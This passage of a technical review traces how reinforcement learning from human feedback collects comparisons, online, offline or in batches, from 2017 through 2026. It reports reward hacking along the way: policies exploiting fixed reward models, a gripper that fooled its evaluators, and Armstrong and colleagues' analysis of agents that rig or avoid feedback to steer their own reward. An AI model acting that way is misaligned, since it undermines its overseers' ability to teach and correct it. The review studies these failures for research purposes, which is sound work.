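The result is also in tension with McKinney's. Comparisons near the current policy made the best use of a fixed number of labels for training that policy, but by McKinney's account, a dataset concentrated on good behaviour makes a reward model bad at training a new agent. Hu and colleagues accept that their learned reward may differ from the true one, and they don't report any relearning test. A team probably has to choose between training one good agent from few labels, which favours comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, and building a reward model to keep, which favours including some labels on earlier and worse behaviour.

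A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy also needs continued feedback. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA at first learned faster than an agent with the true reward, then stopped improving once the feedback ended. In further runs with more labels, spread throughout training, QPA often kept its early lead and on one task finished higher. That fits the case for continuing feedback, but these runs also used more comparisons in total, so the timing alone may not explain the result.

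### When one round of feedback was enough

People gave the feedback in a much larger experiment at DeepMind. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents in a simulated 3D playhouse. A person asks the agent to answer a question or do something, such as putting an object in the bathtub. Two episodes are hard to compare because the rooms, requests and conversations all differ. Raters therefore watched one five-minute episode at a time and marked the moments at which the agent made progress or slipped back. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the program counted this as a preference for the later one. The raters made about 5.1 million marks.

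The reward model, $U$, estimates how well the episode has gone so far. At each step the agent receives the change in this estimate:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the whole history up to time $t$. These rewards add up to $U(x_T) - U(x_0)$, so an agent that gains by approaching an object loses that gain if moving away returns $U$ to its old value. This makes the back-and-forth exploit in the key example less likely. The exploit is still possible because $U$ depends on the whole history and could rise with each repetition.

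In the main experiment, all the marks were collected first, and the reward model stayed fixed while the agent trained. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's episodes successful. This was 93% of the rate for humans in the same role and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained by imitation alone. The agent achieved this despite the risk, suggested by the 2018 reasoning, that it would exploit a fixed reward model.

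Several features that the Pong agents of 2017 lacked probably protected it. The agent started from a competent imitation of human players and kept training to imitate them throughout, which limited how far it could drift. The raters had also marked episodes with human players, so the reward model was trained on good behaviour that the agent could not yet produce. The program also created examples of bad behaviour by swapping an episode's instruction for another or shuffling the agent's spoken answers.

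Abramson and colleagues then tested whether a second round would help, using only the request to build a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had people mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. People then marked another 66,000 episodes played by the new agent. The researchers trained the reward model on both sets and used it to train a second agent, again starting from the imitation agent. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than humans on the tower test.

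The second reward model was trained on 121,000 episodes, against 55,000 for the first, so the improvement could have come from the extra episodes, from the better agent they showed, or from both. Collecting the other 66,000 episodes with the original agent as a control would have settled this, but it would have been expensive. Abramson and colleagues describe reward models of this kind as "local", useful only near the current policy, and say that people must supply more marks as training proceeds. The tower result is consistent with that view, but one round was enough to reach 89%.

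Fixed comparisons can also suffice when the agent learns only from recordings, as in the orbit example from Shin, Dragan and Brown's *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. However, good performance does not always show that the comparisons helped. If most of the recordings show competent behaviour, an algorithm that stays close to them may do well without any information about the reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) therefore first looks for standard tasks on which a constant reward, zero or otherwise, does not give good performance, since only those tasks can be used to test whether an agent learned anything from the comparisons.

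A fixed set of comparisons is therefore most likely to be enough when the clips include both the kind of behaviour the final policy will show and worse behaviour for contrast, when something keeps the policy near what the clips cover, and when success depends on the learned reward. The playhouse agent met at least the first two conditions fairly well. The Atari agents trained with frozen reward models had varied comparisons, but they could explore freely for 50 million steps.

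### Agents that can steer what they learn

Continuing feedback carries a risk that neither the Atari nor the robot experiments measured. If people keep adjusting the reward in response to what the agent does, the agent's behaviour affects which reward it ends up with. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had given this as a reason to fix a learned reward in advance, but the frozen Atari models showed a danger of doing so. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed the risk from continuing feedback.

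The paper's simplest example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as its goal. The goal of being a banker is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the goal of being a doctor yields 1. If the child maximises reward and already knows that its mother would say banker and its father would say doctor, it will ask its mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it chose its own goal when it chose whom to ask.

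To define this in general, let $h$ be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and let $e(h)$ be the reward function it has learned by the end. If the process leaves several candidates open, $e(h)$ is their average, weighted by probability. A learning process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and if this also holds from any later point in the history onwards. In other words, the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn. In the example, the policy of asking the mother gives the banker's reward function $R_B$, and asking the father gives the doctor's, $R_D$. The sums differ, so the process is riggable. If the child had no idea what either parent would say, and all four combinations of answers were equally likely, either question would give $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. The process would then be unriggable.

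An agent in a riggable process may do things that are bad by every standard it could adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her is then worth 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father.

The agent may also avoid feedback. Armstrong and colleagues put the example on a small grid, with money at one end, a stethoscope at the other, and two parents who would both answer "doctor" if asked. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each goal a weight of one half, so it goes straight for the money, which it values at $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. If it asked first, it would learn that only the stethoscope counts, and could earn less than 1. It therefore doesn't ask, and it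 scores −0.1 by the standard both parents would have given it.

Under this definition, the 2017 setup is vulnerable to rigging. Raters compare different clips when a robot stands still than when it attempts flips, and their answers produce different reward models. Armstrong and colleagues call the 2017 approach particularly powerful for correcting bad rewards, but conclude that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

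An agent will not necessarily take advantage of this. The agents in their paper know how the learning process works and plan for the reward function they will have at the end. The 2017 agents maximised the output of the current reward model and had no representation of the rater. They could have learned to steer the reward model only by trial and error, if an action changed a person's answer and the retrained network then gave higher rewards. But retraining changed the rewards in all 16 copies of the game at once, whatever each copy had been doing, so the learning algorithm had little chance of crediting the right action. Deliberate steering therefore seems very unlikely in those experiments, though no one tested for it. It would be more plausible in an agent that could predict its raters' reactions.

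Steering by accident is much easier. The gripper in OpenAI's example won its evaluators' approval without any plan to deceive them.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a general solution, which is to give the agent the reward function that people would have taught it if it had followed some fixed default policy. The agent's actual behaviour then has no effect on the reward function. For comparisons between clips, one way to do this is to have people compare clips produced only by the default policy, then train the agent on the resulting reward model. If the default is an untrained policy, this is the offline collection that failed on Pong. A more varied default would give better coverage, but someone would have to know in advance which behaviour the agent would discover.

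## 2019 to 2023, language models: from continuous to batched collection

A pretrained language model is a far better starting policy than a randomly initialised network. Some of its first answers are good, so even the earliest comparisons contain information about good writing, which weakens the case for collecting comparisons throughout training. The OpenAI team that applied the 2017 approach to language models in 2019 still expected continuous collection to be crucial and built its system around it. Within a year, OpenAI had switched to large batches.

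### Online and offline collection side by side

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, it continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Three of the paper's eight authors, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

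For each question, a person saw four answers to the same prompt and picked the best one. The reward model gives each whole answer a single score. The predicted probability that an answer is picked is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options. An answer that scores 2 when the others score 1, 1 and 0 has a predicted probability of 0.53.

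In the online version, people kept answering questions about the current policy while it trained. Before the policy could write its $n$-th answer, out of 2 million in all, the system needed this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training and $N$ is the final total. Suppose the total is 60,000, as in the largest summarising runs, and 10,000 of them (an invented figure) are collected before training. Halfway through training, the large bracket equals $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$, so the system has requested 75% of the 50,000 later labels, bringing the total to 47,500. The 2017 schedule had also requested about 75% of its later labels by halfway, but the new one tails off more sharply, with only 500 labels requested in the last tenth of training.

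Training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. The team trained the reward model before the policy's first answer and then 19 more times, at equal steps in the number of labels. Each retraining started again from the original language model and went once through all the labels collected so far. Most retrainings happened early because most labels arrived early. If the 19 retrainings divided the labels collected after the first training into 20 equal portions, the first retraining came after about 51,000 answers and the last after about 1.55 million. The reward model then stayed fixed for the remaining 450,000 answers, even in the "online" run.

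In the offline version, all the labels were for answers from the original GPT-2, and the reward model was never updated. As in the 2017 test, this changed both the source of the comparisons and when they were collected.

Ziegler and colleagues justify online collection by the distribution shift between the original model's answers and the trained policy's. They cite the 2017 paper for its way of asking people to choose and for observing that a learned reward can speed up early training, but not to support online collection. The two papers share three authors, so the Pong failure very likely played some part in their expectations, though they don't say so.

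On the style tasks, collecting labels online rather than offline made no visible difference. When each model was trained on 5,000 labels, people preferred the offline model's continuations to the online model's 50% of the time for positive sentiment and 48% for description. They preferred the offline models to the original GPT-2 88% and 86% of the time, and training on 20,000 labels did no better than training on 5,000. Ziegler's group suggest that such tasks need very little data, since language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of labelled examples.

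In the table of human evaluations, the online models' summaries beat those of offline models with the same 60,000 labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers also found that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

Each percentage rests on 1,024 texts with three judges per text, so the sampling error is only about three points. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because Ziegler's group could not afford to repeat runs with human labels. In the same table, the online Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on 60% of posts. Extra labels are unlikely to make a model worse, so chance alone can apparently move a result by about ten points, compared with an online advantage of 14 or 15. That advantage appears on both datasets, which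 makes it more believable. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, gives weaker support. The online model led by three points on news, a gap that Ziegler's group say may be largely noise, and by almost nothing on Reddit.

The online models mostly copied, with whole sentences from the source making up 71% of their output on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate (26 of 30 on Reddit and 29 of 30 on news, as judged by the researchers). But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words, and suspected that labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. As with the gripper, fresh comparisons fit the policy more closely to what labelers reward, including their shortcuts. Labelers recruited through the same company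 then judged the online model against the offline one, so they may have rewarded the same shortcuts.

### The KL penalty

All these runs, online and offline, had a safeguard that the 2017 agents lacked. The policy maximised the reward model's score minus a charge for departing from the original language model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\rho$ the original model, while $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the original model to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3. With $\beta = 0.03$, the value for Reddit summaries, the penalty for that answer is 0.07. If the policy is a million times as likely to give it, the penalty is 0.41. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's answers, so a clearly better score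 can outweigh the penalty even when the policy has moved far from the original model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)$, which gives the penalty its name. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different.

The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

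(The paper prints $\beta r$ in the exponent, but the penalty as defined leads to $r/\beta$.) The formula shows how the penalty guards against an overestimate by the reward model, and how weakening the penalty modestly can make a harmless error disastrous. Suppose the original model would write a certain string of gibberish with probability $e^{-200}$, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.03$, the exponential multiplies the string's weight by $e^{167}$, leaving $e^{-33}$, so the ideal policy practically never writes it. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is $e^{250}$, and the ideal policy writes almost nothing else.

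The KL penalty partly substitutes for new labels because it directly restrains the coverage ratio, which could grow unchecked in Pong. When all the comparisons come from the original model, this ratio is $\pi(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more often the new policy gives an answer than the labelled data did. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio.

The penalty restrains the policy only loosely. The sentiment runs used a target divergence of 10, at which a typical continuation is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. Spread over the continuation's 24 tokens (words or parts of words), that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, and the text still looks like ordinary prose. But a factor of 22,000 is too large to give a useful worst-case guarantee on the reward model's error. The method works because a reward model built on a language model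 usually generalises sensibly to text slightly different from its training data.

The penalty also doesn't provide information about answers that nobody has judged. Both versions of the summarising runs used it, so if the online advantage there is real, new labels were still useful despite the penalty. On the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent. Without it, a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score repeated a few cheerful words and word fragments.

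### What continuous collection cost

Ziegler and colleagues found that online collection worked better for summaries, but decided to give it up because it made the system hard to debug. They report that labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system, and nobody could change one part and see the effect. The team often had to switch briefly to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switch back.

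Label quality suffered most from online collection. Training couldn't pause for long to wait for labels, so Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had to check their work while it was already in use. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might have trained on that person's choices. When choosing among four answers, labelers agreed with a researcher only about 40% of the time. Two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The difficulty of the task explains some of this disagreement, but the team thought that data quality was what limited their results and that online collection made it worse. They say this is also why they failed to notice that labelers were rewarding copied sentences.

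One accident shows that up-to-date human feedback does not protect against mistakes elsewhere in the system. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained to produce fluent text that would get the lowest ratings. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest giving every labeler the means to stop a run.

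The comparison between online and offline training does not account for these drawbacks. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it required the same fast turnaround for the offline labels, which got none of the slower checking that offline collection allows. Label quality was therefore similar on both sides, which makes the experiment a fairer test of fresh comparisons but understates how well offline collection could do in practice.

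Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as the "right middle ground". In support, they cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that batched and online training performed about equally well. The Ziegler paper does not include a batched run to compare with the other two.

### Large batches and a fixed reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out the plan on Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They collected comparisons in batches, although they write that they moved "entirely to the offline setting". They sent labelers a large batch of summary pairs, retrained the reward model on all labels so far, and then kept it fixed while training policies against it. Later batches included summaries from those policies.

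The reason they give is the quality of the labels. According to OpenAI's own account, labelers in 2019 had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For the new project OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour so that speed brought no advantage, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room and on video calls. On a subset of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. (Guessing gives 50% here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.)

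Stiennon and colleagues do not mention the 2017 warning against fixed comparisons. They cite the 2017 paper once, among related work on agents in simulated environments, and cite the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues, which had recommended online feedback, only as a source for reward learning in general. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the Stiennon paper, listed the adaptation from online to offline, along with the larger and better-engineered model, as the main extension of the 2019 work, and found little new in it.

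Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit users about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of such comparisons, while a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries won 43%.

Much of the data in this work came from trained policies, which the label "offline" obscures. An appendix lists the sources of both summaries in each comparison, for four successive reward models. Some summaries came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Others came from best-of-N, a simpler procedure in which a model writes many summaries and an earlier reward model selects the highest-scoring one. The table adds up the published counts.

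| Reward model | Comparisons | With at least one summary optimised against an earlier reward model | With at least one summary from a reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 10% | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 19% | 6% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 37% | 23% |

The fourth reward model was used to train the final policies. Its data included 4,037 comparisons between two summaries from an earlier policy. That policy had the same starting model and penalty as the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, but was trained against the third reward model. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 19, compared with 18 for the final policy. The two policies may still have written different kinds of summaries, but the fourth reward model had at least been trained on thousands of summaries from a policy about as far from the starting model as the final one.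 The offline reward model for Pong in 2017 had probably been trained only on the behaviour of an untrained player.

Stiennon and colleagues say they chose which policies to sample from based on what seemed best at the time, and that a simpler procedure could probably reproduce their results.

### Had the fixed reward model gone out of date?

Their measurements of agreement give a rough check on whether a fixed reward model stays accurate on the outputs of the policy trained against it. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the policy model of the same size before reinforcement learning, and on 62.3% of pairs from the final policy. Taken alone, this drop suggests that the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed.

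But people's agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (the second figure has a standard error of about six points), presumably because the final policy's summaries are more alike and so harder to choose between. In both cases, the reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. ROUGE's agreement with labelers dropped from 57% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

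This is some of the best evidence that a reward model can stay fixed throughout a policy's training without becoming useless. But both summaries in each pair came from the same policy, so the test wouldn't show if the reward model overrated everything that policy wrote by the same amount.

Comparisons of the current policy's answers may be more relevant than older ones but have noisier labels. Two answers from one well-trained policy are often nearly equally good, and people then disagree more. Across the whole project, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers comparing two summaries from one reinforcement-learning policy, to about 85%, for the most proficient labelers on the easiest pairs.

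Labelers' standards can shift over repeated rounds of collection, but this turned out to be manageable. Ziegler's team at first asked for scores from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy. MacGlashan and colleagues had seen the same effect in people rating a virtual dog. Stiennon's group checked for drift by including in most batches a set of pairs that always came from the same two sources. The share of labelers who preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant, which fits the idea that rising standards affect comparisons less than ratings.

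### Why it worked when the 2017 test had failed

The success of a fixed reward model in 2020 seemed to conflict with the 2017 warning. Readers discussing this online suggested better labels, the KL penalty and larger models as reasons.

The discussion confused the difference from 2017 with the improvement between 2019 and 2020, which have different explanations. The penalty might explain the difference from 2017, but the commenter who had trained a model to write tunes objected that the 2019 system already had one, so it couldn't explain why the 2020 summaries were better. The commenter who had suggested the penalty agreed, and attributed that improvement to label quality and model size. The objector had reason to doubt the label quality explanation, because he had rated every tune himself, which ruled out misunderstanding between researcher and labeler, and the training had still gone badly.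 He suspected that his model had been too small to learn his taste from the number of ratings he could give.

The evidence is strongest for the penalty, because Stiennon and colleagues varied it directly. They trained policies against a fixed copy of the third reward model, using different values of $\beta$. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted quality kept rising while labelers' real preferences fell, until higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less. At a divergence of about 250, the policy turned almost every post into the same misspelled complaint, followed by a rude plea for help. Even after a few rounds of fresh labels, including nearly 2,600 comparisons that involved a reinforcement-learning policy's summaries, the reward model was not safe to optimise without restraint.

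The same experiment shows that large reward models can be exploited even on realistic tasks. Their accuracy on held-back comparisons did improve with size, by about 1.8 percentage points per doubling across models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points. Going from the 774 million parameters used in 2019 to 6.7 billion is about three doublings, so on this trend it would add between five and six points, as much as multiplying the number of labels by more than 30. Nobody measured whether the larger models also withstand more optimisation before they fail.

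Better labels are a plausible cause, and OpenAI evidently thought they mattered, but the paper doesn't test the new models with the old labelers. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But those workers had all passed the same training, so the result is of little use in judging the much larger change since 2019.

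The sources of the comparisons suggest another explanation, which got little attention in the discussion. The policy trained against a fixed reward model, but people had already corrected that model several times using summaries from earlier policies. To measure how much this mattered, Stiennon's group would have needed a second reward model trained on the same number of labels, all for summaries from models that had never trained against a reward, and they didn't train one. The evidence therefore supports the penalty as one cause and a larger reward model as a likely contributor, but the effect of the refreshed batches remains unknown.

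### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Batched collection then became routine in training chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, calls it "iterated online RLHF" and does not fix the number of rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic, and Meta for its 2023 Llama 2 models, typically completed a round about once a week.

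The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Bai and colleagues with the reason for repeating the cycle of data collection and training. A reward model trained on the initial model's answers learns mostly from mediocre ones, and at higher rewards its predictions stop matching how often people prefer an answer. As the policy improves, more of its answers fall in that range. This is the 2017 occupancy argument applied to high rewards, except that here the problem comes from the policy's success and can arise without bizarre behaviour. The survey adds that the cycle is effective but expensive and slow.

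Reinforcement learning can also make a policy's answers more alike, which would leave people with less to compare. Bai and colleagues used several models at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds, so their comparisons were recent but not strictly on-policy. This may have been an advantage, given what McKinney and colleagues later found about reward models trained on only a narrow range of behaviour.

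Bai's group describe the first evidence of a gain as "signs of life". They compared three portions of their data: answers mostly from early models without reinforcement learning, answers that a reward model had picked from several candidates, and answers from the iterated models. Their final reward model scored the second portion higher than the first, and the third highest. This is encouraging but hardly independent evidence, because the final reward model had trained on all three portions and the iterated models had been trained to score well under earlier reward models. Scores would rise in the same way even if the policies had partly learned to exploit features that all the reward models scored too highly.

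In a second test, crowdworkers compared the answers of two policies, one of which had learned from the iterated mixture of data, at various points in training. This is much closer to a controlled comparison than a series of weekly improvements is. How well it isolates the effect of fresh data depends on whether the two reward models had equally many comparisons and whether the policies otherwise trained in the same way. Even with equal numbers, any difference could come from the mixture's more recent answers or from its greater variety.

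For Llama 2, Meta began with about 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets and kept them in the training mixture as it added new ones from its latest models. The reward model therefore continued to train on older and weaker answers, but each week's new comparisons had less influence on it. Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid this dilution in 2017 by training only on the last 3,000 labels.

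*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* cites both projects to support the claim that batches collected during training significantly improve a model in human evaluations. That seems fair as a claim about the whole routine, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. Each round that adds new comparisons to the old ones makes the dataset larger as well as more recent, and an extra million comparisons of the first model's answers might have helped too. A developer under pressure to release a product has little reason to pay for more labels on an obsolete model's answers just to test this.

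The later accounts also show which work people had in mind when they adopted repeated rounds of labelling. *RLHF Deciphered* cites Stiennon's and Bai's papers when explaining the practice, and *Iterative Preference Learning* cites Bai's and Meta's. Neither mentions the 2017 Pong result at that point.

A 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far policies can exploit reward models that stay fixed, so it is relevant to the danger that new comparisons are supposed to remove. It did not test online collection, so developers can't use it to estimate how much of that danger a weekly round of labels would remove.

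## 2024 to 2026: when new comparisons are needed

Each weekly round of labelling gave Anthropic and Meta new answers from their latest models and new judgements of those answers. The answers are cheap because a frozen reward model can score them, but the judgements are expensive. From 2024, researchers tried to establish how much new answers help without new judgements.

### What a fixed set of comparisons has to cover

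Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed two ways of using one fixed set of comparisons. DPO trains the policy directly on them. What they call online RLHF fits a reward model to them, then trains the policy on new answers that this fixed model scores, with a KL penalty. (They cite the 2017 paper as an example of this online method, although Christiano and colleagues kept retraining their reward model.)

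For the online method they prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le O\!\left(C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi^*$ is the best policy by that measure and $\hat\pi$ is the trained one. $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. The coefficient $C_\varepsilon$ limits how many times more often a policy within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the reference model can give any answer than the reference model does. The bound for DPO has the same form, but its coefficient must hold for every possible policy. With answers of 24 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that coefficient exceeds $10^{112}$, because one possible policy always gives the answer the reference model is least likely to give.

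A small example shows why DPO needs so much more. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. A policy that gives A and B 45% of the time each, and C the remaining 10%, fits the comparisons as well as the reference model, since no comparison contains C. Its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, but DPO never measures the divergence on the policy's own answers. The online method measures it on those answers, about one in ten of which would be C.

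Song and colleagues conclude that $J$ can be minus infinity for DPO in such cases. The infinite value comes entirely from the penalty, and C might still be a good answer. Real language models give every answer some small probability, so in practice the penalty would be very large but finite.

The guarantee for the online method is also loose. It allows a divergence of up to $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest reward the model can output and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With rewards capped at 5 and $\beta = 0.03$, which Ziegler's group used for Reddit summaries, the limit is 333, but Stiennon's policy had already degenerated at about 250. Song and colleagues also point out that a single answer can become enormously more frequent even when the average divergence is modest. At a divergence of 10, an answer that the policy gives a tenth of the time could be about $e^{100}$ times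 as frequent as before.

They used the analysis to design a hybrid method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the old comparisons and computes a KL penalty on fresh answers that nobody scores. On Reddit summaries, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three runs of each method, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. The KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. Fresh answers evidently helped here even though no person or model judged them during training.

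### Reward error multiplied by drift

The theorem of Song and colleagues doesn't describe what happens when the reward model's own data come from several policies, as they do after a few rounds of labelling. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow for such mixtures. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, they bound the gap between its average learned reward and its average true reward:

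$$|\hat J(\theta) - J(\theta)| \le C(\theta)\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers that people labelled. $C(\theta)$ measures how far the distribution of the policy's answers, $D_\theta$, has moved from the distribution of labelled answers, $D_{\text{train}}$, and is 1 when the two are identical. It is the root mean square of the ratios between the new and old frequencies, so one rare answer affects it less than it affects the coverage inequality for Pong, which used the largest ratio.

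In an invented example, a reward model scores ordinary answers correctly but scores flattering ones 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Flattery appears in 1% of the labelled answers and in 36% of the trained policy's answers. The root mean squared error on the labelled answers is then 0.05 and $C(\theta)$ is 3.66, so the bound is 0.183, while the actual error is 0.18.

A developer now adds an equal number of answers from the trained policy to the labelled set. Flattery makes up 18.5% of the enlarged set, and $C(\theta)$ falls to 1.10. But the old reward model's root mean squared error is much higher on this set, at 0.215, so the bound rises to 0.236. The bound falls only if retraining on the new labels corrects the model. If retraining cuts the overrating of flattery from 0.5 to 0.1, the bound is 0.047.

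Tang, Chen and He also show that the coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. If labelers judged answers to homework questions and users later ask for medical advice, new answers to the homework questions reduce only the second factor.

The full theorem adds a term for the error from estimating a policy's score on a limited number of prompts and answers, and another for the common practice of cutting off extreme values of the KL penalty. The sampling term shrinks as the policy produces more answers, but the reward term doesn't. Scoring more answers with an outdated reward model therefore makes the estimate more precise without correcting the reward model's errors.

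A developer can't use such a bound to decide when to ask people again, because $L_{\text{train}}$ compares the learned reward with the true reward, which nobody has. Tang, Chen and He acknowledge that pairwise labels don't usually reveal it. They derive a rule for how many answers to sample per prompt, but none for how many comparisons to collect.

The bound also does not account for generalisation. Two models with equal training error get the same guarantee, even if one has learned a sensible rule about flattery and the other has memorised its examples. New labels reduce the error in the formula only if people judge correctly, and the gripper's evaluators did not.

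### New answers scored by an old model

In 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues ran experiments comparing fresh samples with fixed ones. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of people. The offline policies learned directly from these labels, while a smaller preference model trained on the same labels evaluated the online policies' own answers. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters.

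At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. But both kinds of policy improved at first and then got worse as they drifted further.

Online training could do better because its data is more varied. To test this, Tang, Guo and colleagues saved every answer an online run had produced, along with the smaller model's choices, and trained new policies on the same data in random order. On three of the four datasets, this was hardly better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which came from a public site where users compare chatbots, it came much closer to the online result. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm, so the answers only needed to be roughly current.

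This experiment resembles the one missing from the 2017 paper, which would have compared clips from a whole earlier training run in advance, except that the new policies learned directly from the saved pairs and nobody fitted a new reward model to them. The result therefore shows that a policy learns best from answers close to what it currently writes, but not whether a reward model also learns best from answers close to the policy's current ones.

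In another test, Tang, Guo and colleagues did use new judgements. They had the 11-billion-parameter model judge pairs of answers from the finished online policies, then trained offline policies on the results. The offline policies improved only slightly on the starting policy, even though the answers were good and the labels were correct by the experiment's own standard. Data closer to the starting policy's own answers worked better. Labels on excellent answers seem to be of little direct use to a policy that can't yet write such answers.

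The same study measured how well a fixed model predicts choices as the policy drifts away from the model's training data, a measurement Christiano and colleagues never published for Pong. The smaller preference model agreed less with the large one as online training went on. Some of the decline may only mean that the pairs became harder to judge, as in Stiennon's experiment. Tang, Guo and colleagues think the decline partly explains why the online policies eventually got worse.

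Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples matter. They used 64 answers for each policy update but varied how many answers the policy wrote before training on them. When it wrote 64, every update used current answers, but when it wrote 256, these were split across four updates, and the last used answers written three updates earlier. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons scored all the answers.

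They ran this on tasks where the true reward was a simple function of length:

| Task | Where the best answers lie | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Write as little as possible | far from the starting policy | faster learning, shorter answers |
| The same, with mostly very short answers in the labelled data | far from the starting policy | larger advantage |
| Match the average length, 203 | where the starting policy already is | almost none |

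With a model of 1.4 billion parameters and a more realistic reward, fresher samples again gave better results. Reusing each batch several times did less harm than expected from the delay alone. PPO, a common algorithm, did about as well with eight passes over a batch as with one, probably because it ignores answers that have become too unlikely under the current policy.

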